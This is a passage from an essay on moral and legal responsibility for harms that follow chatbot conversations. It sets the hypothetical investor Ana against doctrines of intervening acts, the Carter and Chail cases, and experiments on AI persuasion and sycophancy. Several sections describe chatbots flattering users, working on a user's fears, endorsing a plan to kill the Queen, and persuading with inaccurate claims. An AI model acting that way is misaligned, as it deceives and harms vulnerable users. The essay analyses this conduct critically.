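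Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies make some harms more likely through design. Their example is a chatbot that tells its user "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday", in an app that looks just like the one she uses to message her friends. Ordinary fiction has a frame, such as the covers of a book, that helps keep the story apart from real life. They call a companion chatbot "leaky" fiction because its design makes the two harder to separate. They suspect that companies do this to keep people using the product. If so, a company can't excuse itself by saying that the user should have known better, since it profits from making that harder. If grave harms keep happening despite serious efforts to prevent them, the company may have a duty to withdraw the product.

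Gong (2025) supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. When nobody seems responsible for a harm, he would look first to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and expected to benefit from it. A developer that sells access to an unpredictable adviser fits this description well. So does a deployer, and Ana might too if she gave the chatbot general permission to move her money to save herself time. The principle helps identify the responsible people but doesn't rank them.

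In some cases the deployer should bear the most responsibility. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) argues that when businesses use AI, the deployer typically has decisive control over the system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, and over when a human steps in. A bank that tells its chatbot to recommend the bank's own funds bears more responsibility than the company that trained the model. But when people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, the developer is also the deployer.

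In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) consider a focus on the developer's liability too narrow. People ask chatbots for advice partly because they are lonely, short of time or unable to afford a human counsellor, and no developer caused all of that. This is true, but these circumstances also make the harm easier to foresee. A company that knows its users have nobody else to ask has more reason to be careful about what its chatbot tells them.

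### Foreseeing a kind of harm

A company may know that some conversations will go badly without knowing that Ana's will, just as the makers of Matthias's lifts couldn't know who would get stuck. Voinea and colleagues accept that no company can foresee everything and that monitoring software often misunderstands sarcasm and idioms, but they think foreseeing the category of harm is enough for responsibility.

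Many ordinary duties don't depend on knowing who in particular might be harmed. A driver has a duty not to speed past a school, even without knowing which child might run into the road. The scale of chatbot use strengthens this point. If one conversation in ten thousand goes wrong and a chatbot has a million conversations a day, about a hundred will go wrong each day. The company can foresee this harm even though it can't name the people affected.

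But the category can't be too broad. Any company could foresee that some users will lose money after asking for advice, because clients of excellent human advisers do too. Knowing this doesn't tell the company what to change. It is much more useful to know that the chatbot keeps arguing with users who are having second thoughts about investing all their savings, because engineers can test for that and train the model to behave differently. So the objection refutes the claim that a developer is responsible for every bad outcome, but not the claim that it is responsible for patterns it could have found and fixed.

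### Monitoring and privacy

The other objection is that a company can foresee more harm if it watches its users more closely. Bertina and Shakeri cite research suggesting that people confide in chatbots partly because they are less afraid of embarrassment and judgment. Ana might never have mentioned her fear of poverty if she had thought an employee would read it. A duty to monitor could therefore take away something users value, and it would give companies a respectable excuse to collect more data.

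It could also reward ignorance, because a company responsible only for what its monitoring reveals can reduce its responsibility by keeping no records. A developer that releases a model for people to run on their own computers can't monitor their conversations or force them to install an improved version. Voinea and colleagues' argument from continuing control is much weaker for such a company, which is closer to a novelist whose book is already in the shops.

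Their argument doesn't depend entirely on monitoring, because they hold that companies can foresee some risks from the design alone. Before the release, a developer can have testers play a worried investor for a month without reading anyone's private messages, so privacy doesn't excuse a company that never tested its product. After the release, the developer can use software to count how often conversations follow a dangerous pattern, but even this requires a program to process what people wrote. Privacy therefore limits what we can ask of a company, especially when it would have to identify a particular person in danger, which aggregate counts can't do. Users might reasonably give up more privacy to prevent suicides than to prevent bad investments.

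### What Ana and the company each answer for

Whoever wrote the printed guide must answer for any careless advice in it, but the decision to invest everything was Ana's. When she asks a chatbot instead, the company owes her an explanation for any false answer that contributed to her loss. It also deserves some blame if it knew that its model often got such questions wrong and did nothing about it.

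On this view, the developer's greatest obligation concerns the month the chatbot spent giving Ana arguments and praise. The developer combined memory, a warm manner and endless patience in one product, and it could have tested how the combination would affect someone who was hesitating. If it didn't, it bears the largest share of responsibility for how the chatbot treated her, though Ana is still responsible for risking everything on one restaurant. If the developer did test for this and took sensible precautions, it may owe her an explanation but not deserve blame.

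When the chatbot also moves the money, whoever connected it to her account had a duty to guard against payments she hadn't properly considered. That might be the developer or her bank.

Ana's sister made no decision, so no fault of her own reduces her claim. If a court held Ana and the company each liable for the full loss, the sister would have to collect from the company, because Ana has nothing left. The company would probably argue that it never touched the money, and that Ana's free decision came between anything its chatbot wrote and the loss.

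## Whether the user's own choice breaks the link

The company's best answer to Ana's sister is that Ana made up her own mind. Lawyers call a later choice that breaks the causal link between someone's conduct and a harm an intervening act. If Ana's decision was one, the chatbot's messages are only part of the background. Any company whose system talks but doesn't act can try this defence. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims over several deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT to depend on causation.

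### When a later choice takes over

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Any harm depends on countless conditions, and they wanted to explain how judges and the rest of us pick out the cause. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, retells one of their examples. A man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die when a second man, who isn't working with him, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, even if the first man had hoped for one.

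Under Hart and Honoré's general rule, someone else's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally breaks a person's link to a harm. An act isn't free if it is done under threat, or informed if the person is mistaken about what she is doing. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords relied on the rule to clear a man of manslaughter after he supplied a drug to an adult, who chose to take it and died. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critique of the rule, argues that this is a strange example of freedom, because philosophers often use the addict reaching for a drug as an example of someone who isn't free.

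Honoré defends the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). Without such a limit, he writes, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to her parents, her teacher, her doctor and whoever gave her a grant. We would lose part of our sense of who we are if we had to share all our successes and failures. People who hold Ana alone responsible make a similar point when they appeal to respect for her choices.

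### Acting because of someone's words

However, Hart and Honoré thought that some free acts leave the link intact. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* sets out two exceptions. The first is providing an opportunity that people commonly exploit. If you leave your car unlocked in an area full of thieves, you are partly responsible for the theft, although the thief acted freely. The second is giving someone a reason to act. If you bribe, advise or persuade someone to do something, she acts because of what you told her, and we say that you induced her to do it. You can still be linked to the result even if her act was fully voluntary.

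Because of this exception, it matters that a chatbot can talk. The shop that sold Ana the pen she signed with supplied a means. The pen helps explain how she invested, but if you asked her why, she wouldn't mention it, and she might well repeat the chatbot's arguments. A chatbot can also supply means, for example by explaining how to make a bank transfer, and it can switch from means to reasons within a few lines. So we have to read each conversation to tell which rule applies.

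According to Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a chatbot's advice can contribute to Ana's decision if it was one of the reasons that together were enough for her. She would not need to prove that she would have kept her savings without the advice. Many reasons bear on a decision, and often nobody can tell whether removing one would have changed it. Honoré treats advice and encouragement as weaker influences that only resemble causing, whereas we would naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another person causes what that person does.

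A chatbot may not be able to induce anyone to act, though. A woman who invests because she took a rainbow for a sign acts for a reason, but nobody gave her that reason. If Keshet is right that a model's sentences mean nothing to the model, the chatbot's arguments are like the rainbow in one respect. But a company trained the system to produce arguments and sold access to them. So if anyone induced Ana to invest, it was probably the company, even though it had never heard of her restaurant.

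### When one act belongs to two people

Hart and Honoré's rule draws on the idea that an act can belong to only one person. If Ana's will controlled her decision, nobody else's did. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose work *Novus Actus and Beyond* builds on, rejected this idea. He thought that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and compared this to pulling a trigger. If a slight remark is enough to make someone act, her own character explains most of what she does, but if it takes enormous pressure, the act also belongs to the person who applied it.

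Hart and Honoré's formula and Feinberg's approach seem to give opposite results in *R v Wallace*. A woman attacked her former lover with acid, leaving him paralysed by pain, dependent on nurses and permanently disfigured. He asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal, only after doctors ruled out the improvement he had hoped for. His request was about as deliberate and informed as a choice can be, so on Hart and Honoré's formula it seems to break the link between the attack and his death. On Feinberg's approach it does not, because hardly anything less than the ruin of his life would have led him to ask. The Court of Appeal thought a jury should decide whether she had caused his death, and the jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

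Feinberg's own test is how "expectable" the later act was. The more expectable the act, the less it breaks the link, whether or not it was voluntary. This test suits cases where a company can foresee a kind of harm without knowing which user will suffer it.

The speaker's intentions also matter. Courts often say that intended consequences are never too remote, meaning that someone who sets out to cause a harm is still liable if it happens in a surprising way. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains why this is fair. We usually excuse people for results they couldn't foresee because those results gave them no reason to act differently, but someone who wants the harm already has that reason. If a chatbot wants nothing, and nobody at the company wanted Ana to lose her money, this argument doesn't apply, and the case against the company depends on what it could have foreseen.

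### Why complicity fits a chatbot badly

Criminal law has a separate way of holding people responsible when they act through others. If Anne pays Bill to kill her enemy and he does it, Bill is the principal and Anne is his accomplice. Capps traces the usual explanation to a 1985 article by Sanford Kadish. On this explanation, Bill's free act breaks the causal link between Anne and the death, so she can't be treated as the killer and is instead held guilty of Bill's crime.

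Dyson (2022) explains in *The Contribution of Complicity* that under English law, an accomplice's help or encouragement must contribute significantly to the crime, though the crime might have happened without it. Someone who procures a crime must do more, because the crime must be one that would not have happened otherwise. A later encyclopedia entry, also called *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of someone who reminds a killer how much he hates the man he is about to kill, which may change nothing. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to call such help straightforwardly causal.

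Roughly, an accomplice must also know what crime the other person is planning and intend to help or encourage it. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a murderer without knowing his plans is not his accomplice.

A chatbot may encourage someone for weeks, as an accomplice would, but it probably lacks an accomplice's intention. The company that made it has intentions but, like the shopkeeper, doesn't know about the particular plan. So neither has both the act and the state of mind that complicity requires. Complicity also requires that the principal did something wrong, and investing in a restaurant isn't wrong. Ana's case therefore needs a different approach, as do most cases in which people harm only themselves.

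The law also recognises that people can commit crimes through an instrument. Capps mentions a thief who programs a drone to take a wallet. A person who tricks an innocent messenger into delivering poison is in much the same position. When a chatbot feeds a user's delusions, the user differs from the messenger because nobody is using the user for anything.

### Judging agents that have no intentions

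If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by having a chatbot speak for it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) agree that language models lack the intentions needed to induce or encourage wrongdoing. To keep companies from avoiding liability this way, they propose judging what the models do by objective standards and holding the people and companies behind them responsible for the consequences.

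Ayres and Balkin borrow two techniques that courts already use for people. A court can treat someone as having intended a result if she knew it was practically certain, whatever she actually intended. Or it can ignore her intentions and compare her conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin propose a legal presumption that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Where courts ask whether a human acted knowingly or recklessly, for an AI program they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it took reasonable care.

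Ayres and Balkin model this on the law of agency, in which a "principal" is the person an agent works for. (In criminal law, the principal is the person who commits the crime.) A principal can be liable for what an agent does on her behalf and for training or supervising the agent badly. They add that someone who offers a program to the public can be liable for risks that a reasonable person would have noticed. Their guiding rule is that replacing a human agent with a machine should not reduce the care anyone owes.

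Ayres and Balkin argue against giving a program the protection we give human speakers. American law often requires proof of a speaker's state of mind so that people won't censor themselves for fear of being sued or prosecuted, but a program has no liberty to protect and isn't afraid of anything. Its maker may be afraid of lawsuits, though, and its users lose out if it becomes too cautious, as they might under Floridi's proposal. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights don't normally excuse a speaker who deserves no protection, and that a standard of reasonable care can allow for the value of what a system does. That is a fair answer if courts do take this value into account.

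Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe AI conduct as intentional. They point to experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and apply it to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would attribute the conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person.

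Both proposals are about whom courts should hold liable. They don't show that a chatbot really intends anything, and a company that fails to take reasonable care is less blameworthy than a person who means harm. Ana could win her case under Ayres and Balkin's standard and still be wrong to think that someone had set out to exploit her.

### A conviction for words alone

Two criminal cases show how judges have dealt with encouragement, which came from a teenager in one and a chatbot in the other.

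Conrad Roy was eighteen when he died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was seventeen. They rarely met and kept in touch by text and phone. Roy had attempted suicide several times and had always stopped or sought rescue. At first Carter urged him to get professional help. After he refused, she helped him plan his death, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it. They were on the phone during the final attempt. When he became frightened and stopped, she told him to go back. He did, and she did not call for help.

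Nobody recorded the calls, so the main evidence of what Carter told Roy was a message she sent to a friend two months later. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, found that her earlier pressure was reckless but did not cause his death. The judge reasoned that Roy was the cause of his own actions until he broke off the attempt. Stopping ended this "chain of self-causation", and Carter's instruction then caused his death.

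In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter in the death of Conrad Roy. Her lawyers had argued that Roy caused his own death, and she described her conduct as mere encouragement. The court replied that she had coerced him, in the sense of overpowering his will. It stressed that Roy was young, confused and mentally ill, and that Carter was his closest, and perhaps only, confidant in the plan. It also distinguished her conduct from that of a doctor or relative who supports a terminally ill adult facing a difficult choice.

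The prosecution had to prove that Carter was reckless, not that she wanted Roy to die. In Massachusetts, conduct can be reckless if the person knew of the danger or if an ordinary person in her position would have realised it. The court found that Carter met both tests. The second test, which Massachusetts already applies to people, resembles the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose for machines.

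The judge's view that the weeks of pressure had no part in causing Roy's death is harder to accept, because a single instruction could overpower Roy only because of that pressure. The judge may have taken this view because he needed a moment at which Roy stopped acting freely. On Feinberg's account, the judge could have found that Roy acted voluntarily throughout and that Carter was responsible as well.

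### The intruder at Windsor Castle

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged nineteen, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill.

Earlier that month he had joined Replika and created a companion called Sarai. He told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied "That's very wise", according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*, and assured him he could do it. Three days before he went to the castle, it reassured him about acting sooner than he had planned.

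Chail had formed his plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, before he used the app. One psychiatrist thought that his lonely, depressed and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought this encouragement might have strengthened his intentions but did not reduce his responsibility.

In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day. He said Chail had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot and would join her after death. But the judge found Chail's responsibility "still significant", because the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and Chail had taken steps towards it while well. Hilliard reduced the sentence for each offence by about a sixth for mental disorder and made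 no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. Chail received nine years, beginning in a secure hospital.

The court used the chatbot mainly as evidence of what Chail believed, and nobody treated it as an accomplice. Chail was the only defendant, so the court had no reason to decide whether the chatbot's maker had done anything wrong, or what a company owes to someone like him.

Chail's case shows how different a chatbot can be from a human accomplice, who usually wants the plan to succeed. Two weeks before the break-in, his chatbot, Sarai, had also told him that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it. Sarai seems to have given whatever loving or supportive answer suited his latest message, whether this helped the plan or undermined it. This is a reason to doubt that it intended a killing, but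 it does not show that such a system is safe for a lonely teenager.

### When influence reduces the user's own responsibility

Unlike Roy and Chail, most users are not ill. Asking how each kind of influence affects the conditions of control and knowledge can help show which kinds leave these users fully responsible.

Rational persuasion can influence a person's decision without reducing her responsibility for it. If the chatbot had shown Ana accurate accounts from similar restaurants and answered her questions honestly, it might have influenced her decision a great deal, but she would be no less responsible for it.

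Flattery usually makes little difference to whether the user's choice breaks the link. It makes her more confident without giving her a reason to be, but adults know that people give compliments easily, and we expect them to allow for that. In Feinberg's terms, if a little praise is enough to make someone risk her savings, most of the explanation lies with her. This is less convincing if the flattery goes on for a month, or if she thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser and so doesn't know to discount its praise.

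Exploiting a known weakness is more serious, as *R v Field* shows. Field convinced a man of his affection, knowing that the man had named him in his will. He secretly drugged the man to make him think he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink the whisky that contributed to his death. The man knew he was drinking whisky, and nobody forced him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that Field was responsible because he had spent months undermining the man's trust in himself and giving him reasons to drink. Someone who deliberately exploits another person's weakness isn't excused because that person gave in easily.

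That argument is about Field's responsibility, not his victim's. The victim was less responsible than an ordinary heavy drinker, because Field had damaged his ability to judge what was good for him. A weakness alone doesn't excuse someone. Many people who fear poverty make sensible decisions about money, so Ana's fear would reduce her responsibility only if exploiting it stopped her from taking in the reasons against investing.

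Feeding a person's delusion undermines the knowledge condition, because someone who believes she is talking to an angel doesn't know what she is doing in the relevant sense. But Chail's case shows that we also consider how she came to be in that state and what she had already decided. He had chosen his target while he was well. Suppose a user with no such plan comes to believe that her neighbours are spying on her, after months of a chatbot agreeing with her. Her only free choice along the way may have been to keep talking to an app that millions of people use safely. She seems much less responsible than Chail for anything she then does.

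Philosophers test their theories of control on a more extreme case, Derk Pereboom's story of neuroscientists who manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit murder. The man still responds to reasons and does what he wants to do, yet many people feel that he isn't to blame. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that the process behind his decision isn't his own. No chatbot has that kind of power, but their answer suggests asking whether, after a long conversation, the user would still recognise the way she reached her decision as her own if she saw how the chatbot had influenced it.

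### Whether the speaker's share can grow while the user's stays the same

Suppose two friends give Ana the same advice, word for word. One expects the restaurant to succeed, while the other thinks it will fail but will earn a commission if she invests. She trusts them equally and would make the same decision after hearing either. Her knowledge and control are the same in both cases, so she is equally responsible, but the second friend is far more to blame than the first.

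This shows that a speaker's responsibility can increase while the listener's stays the same, because some of what makes a speaker blameworthy has no effect on the listener. Likewise, if two companies release identical chatbots and only one knows that its chatbot wears down hesitant investors, that company is more to blame, but Ana's responsibility is the same whichever chatbot she used.

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a free and informed choice always breaks the link, so a court that wants to hold the speaker responsible must first find that the listener wasn't free or wasn't informed. This may explain the strained reasoning in *Carter* and *Field*. The judge in *Carter* had to find that Roy's will was overpowered. In *Field*, the trial judge told the jury that the victim's choice was informed only if he knew the drink was meant to kill him. The Court of Appeal compared him to a weak swimmer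 whose false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the swimmer relies on the promise for his safety, whereas Field's victim knew exactly what he was drinking. Field's plan was wicked, but the court treated that wickedness as a gap in the victim's knowledge.

Honoré's example of the student suggests that people can still own what they do if we give the speaker a share in every decision, though he might object that they can't. The student can thank an excellent teacher without giving up any of the credit for her result, and we can praise the teacher without thinking less of the student. We should be able to share responsibility for failures in the same way.

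Deception and sustained pressure make the speaker more responsible and the listener less responsible, because they leave the listener less able to judge. Sometimes only the listener's responsibility is reduced, as when she has an illness that the speaker had no way of knowing about. So we have to judge each party on what they knew and controlled.

### Ana's questions and Ana's month

If Ana only asks the chatbot questions and its answers are true, her choice is free, deliberate and informed, and it breaks the link between the company and her loss. If the chatbot falsely tells her that a partner can never lose more than half her stake, and she relies on that, her choice is not informed on that point. Her choice then doesn't break the link, even under Hart and Honoré's rule, although the company may still have taken reasonable care. Ana shares the responsibility if she had good reason to check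 such an important answer.

The company's defence is weaker after the month of argument and praise. The chatbot gave her reasons and she acted on them, so her decision may have been free and still not break the link. But the company is responsible only if it could also have expected people in her position to respond as she did. When the chatbot responded to her fear of being poor, it did what a manipulator does, though probably without a manipulator's intentions. If the company knew that its system responded to users' fears this way, it can't use how easily she gave in as an excuse.

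Ana is probably only slightly less responsible than if she had decided alone. She was well, she had a month to think, and she could have asked her sister. She would be less responsible still if she had tried to raise doubts and the chatbot had left her unable to take them seriously.

The company could still argue that Ana had made up her mind before she typed her first message, just as Chail had bought his crossbow before he met Sarai. If so, the chatbot only strengthened a decision she had already made. Lipton suggests asking whether a factor made the outcome more likely than it would have been without it. Nobody can rerun Ana's month without the chatbot, but researchers can compare groups of people who have and haven't talked to one.

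## How far conversation with a machine changes decisions

Researchers test whether chatbots change what people do by assigning people at random to different conversations. Half might talk to a chatbot that argues for signing a petition, and half to one that chats about something neutral. Suppose 43 in 100 sign after the argument and 30 in 100 after the neutral chat. Because people were assigned at random, the argument produced about 13 extra signatures per 100 people, but nobody can tell which of the 43 signers would not have signed without it.

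Experiments can still test the assumptions people make when they argue about Ana, such as that she weighed the chatbot's reasons or that a month of praise could substantially affect her decision.

It helps to distinguish three outcomes: what someone reports believing (opinion), what they say they will do (intention), and what they do (conduct). Ana could have formed a good opinion of the restaurant, and even planned to invest, without putting any money in.

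### Moral advice with and without reasons

The early experiments were about moral judgment. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it answered yes and sometimes no. They then showed one of these answers to each person considering the "bridge" version of the trolley dilemma, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it.

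*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether the reasons ChatGPT gave for its answers persuaded people. In the study, 1,269 people in the United States read either the full answer or only the sentence containing the recommendation. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to |
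|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but neither the argument nor the supposed source had a statistically detectable effect. Participants weren't any more likely to follow advice that came with an argument, although they found it more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a horrible choice welcome any advice that relieves them of it, and afterwards find reasons to call the advice plausible.

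If this is right, a chatbot's influence does not come from its ability to argue, at least for this kind of judgment. That does not help the company much, because advising someone is a way of inducing her to act even if the adviser never explains the advice. But it weakens the claim that respect for Ana requires us to hold her alone responsible because she weighed the reasons. People who accept a recommendation as readily without reasons as with them may not be weighing the reasons much.

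The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The participants read a short exchange instead of talking to a chatbot, and nothing in their own lives depended on the answer. The arguments were only a few sentences long. Every participant received advice, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have thought without any.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Arguments seem to matter more when people already have opinions, as they do about politics. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. On average, the models persuaded people about as well as humans did, with a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. But the results varied widely between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the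 twelve comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message with no conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

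The team then looked for what made some conversations more persuasive than others:

- **Facts and evidence.** Telling a model to use plenty of information moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.
- **Training.** For models that anyone can download, the team trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best, and used the winner each time. This added 2.3 points.
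- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points, and no method of doing so added more than one.

The small effect of personalisation is some evidence against the view that the chatbot tipped Ana's decision by using her fear. However, the models in these experiments were given a stranger's initial opinion, their explanation of it and, in some versions, facts such as age and party. None had weeks of conversation about the person's fears to draw on. The result counts against the popular idea that a short profile lets a machine find the perfect argument for each person, but it provides little evidence about how far a chatbot could sway someone who has long confided in it.

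The findings on training bear more directly on the developer's responsibility. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The more persuasive version was also less accurate, with the share of accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points lower. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect rather than the cause of the greater persuasiveness, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. How persuasive a chatbot is, and how truthful it is while persuading, depend heavily on its developer's choices.

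### Against champions and canvassers

Newer models are more persuasive than people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points.

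The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This may help explain why Hölbling and colleagues found no difference between humans and machines, since many of the studies they pooled gave each side one short message.

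The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Nobody knows why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. The second explanation would be closer to Krügel's result, because people would be responding to how strong the case looks rather than to the arguments in it.

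These effects also fade. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for politics but less so for a decision like Ana's, because her opinion of the restaurant only had to last until she had paid.

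### Encouragement after a quarrel

In all these experiments, the models were instructed to persuade. An ordinary chatbot is not, but it may approve of whatever its user already wants to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how such approval affects people who have fallen out with someone.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

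In the most realistic of three experiments reported in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 Americans recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the approving version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

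The other two experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger there, perhaps because people change their minds more easily about a quarrel that isn't theirs. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Writing such a letter for researchers is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box, but it is still quite different from facing the other person.

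People preferred the version that gave them approving replies. In the live conversations, they trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. If Ana went back every evening because the chatbot praised her, she behaved much as these participants said they would.

The main weakness is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people sorry rather than approval making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Still, the approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so developers can use the comparison to judge what might change if they made their models more critical.

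### Signatures and small donations

Much less research measures what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a model for about seven minutes. With most of them, the model argued for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

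Across the different versions of the conversation, the effect on opinions was uncorrelated with the effect on signing. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how and when they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques increased it by 23.7. We therefore can't assume that whatever changes people's minds will also change what they do.

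A further analysis found that the models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but changed conduct mainly among people who already had. Conversation seems to move people to act most easily when they like an idea but haven't yet acted on it. This weakens the company's defence that Ana had made up her mind before she typed anything, although the defence is stronger if she had already arranged the payment.

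The last of the experiments with expert persuaders had a similar result for very small donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

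Overlapping teams wrote the two papers. They paid people to take part, and the acts required very little of them. Giving away 21 pence that you have just received is very different from risking fifteen years of savings, so the effect on one is not a sound basis for estimating the effect on the other.

### Whether people notice the influence

Telling users that they are talking to an AI may make them more suspicious without making them any harder to influence with flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. Participants who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less and thought its advice was worse, but its approval affected their judgment just as much. A friendly tone made no detectable difference to participants' judgment either.

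They may also be suspicious of the wrong things. The people Shi and colleagues interviewed readily noticed when a chatbot claimed false authority, pushed a product or pried into private matters, but they often missed flattery and politeness or took them for normal service. Some noticed the manipulation but liked it because it was comforting or convenient. These participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which Ana could not do.

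False claims are also hard to spot. In the contest with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Listeners who heard inaccurate claims were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot.

These results make it harder to rely on the user's knowledge. Ana knew she was talking to a machine, and probably knew such machines can be wrong. But she may have been unable to tell from the conversation alone that the machine's approval was affecting her, or which of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out falsehoods, accuracy will depend on those who build and deploy the systems.

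### What logged conversations add

Experiments last minutes and avoid serious harm. Logs of real conversations can cover longer periods and include serious harm, but they lack a comparison group. In the largest study of such logs, Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used a model to check a week of Claude conversations from December 2025 for distortion of users' beliefs, values or actions.

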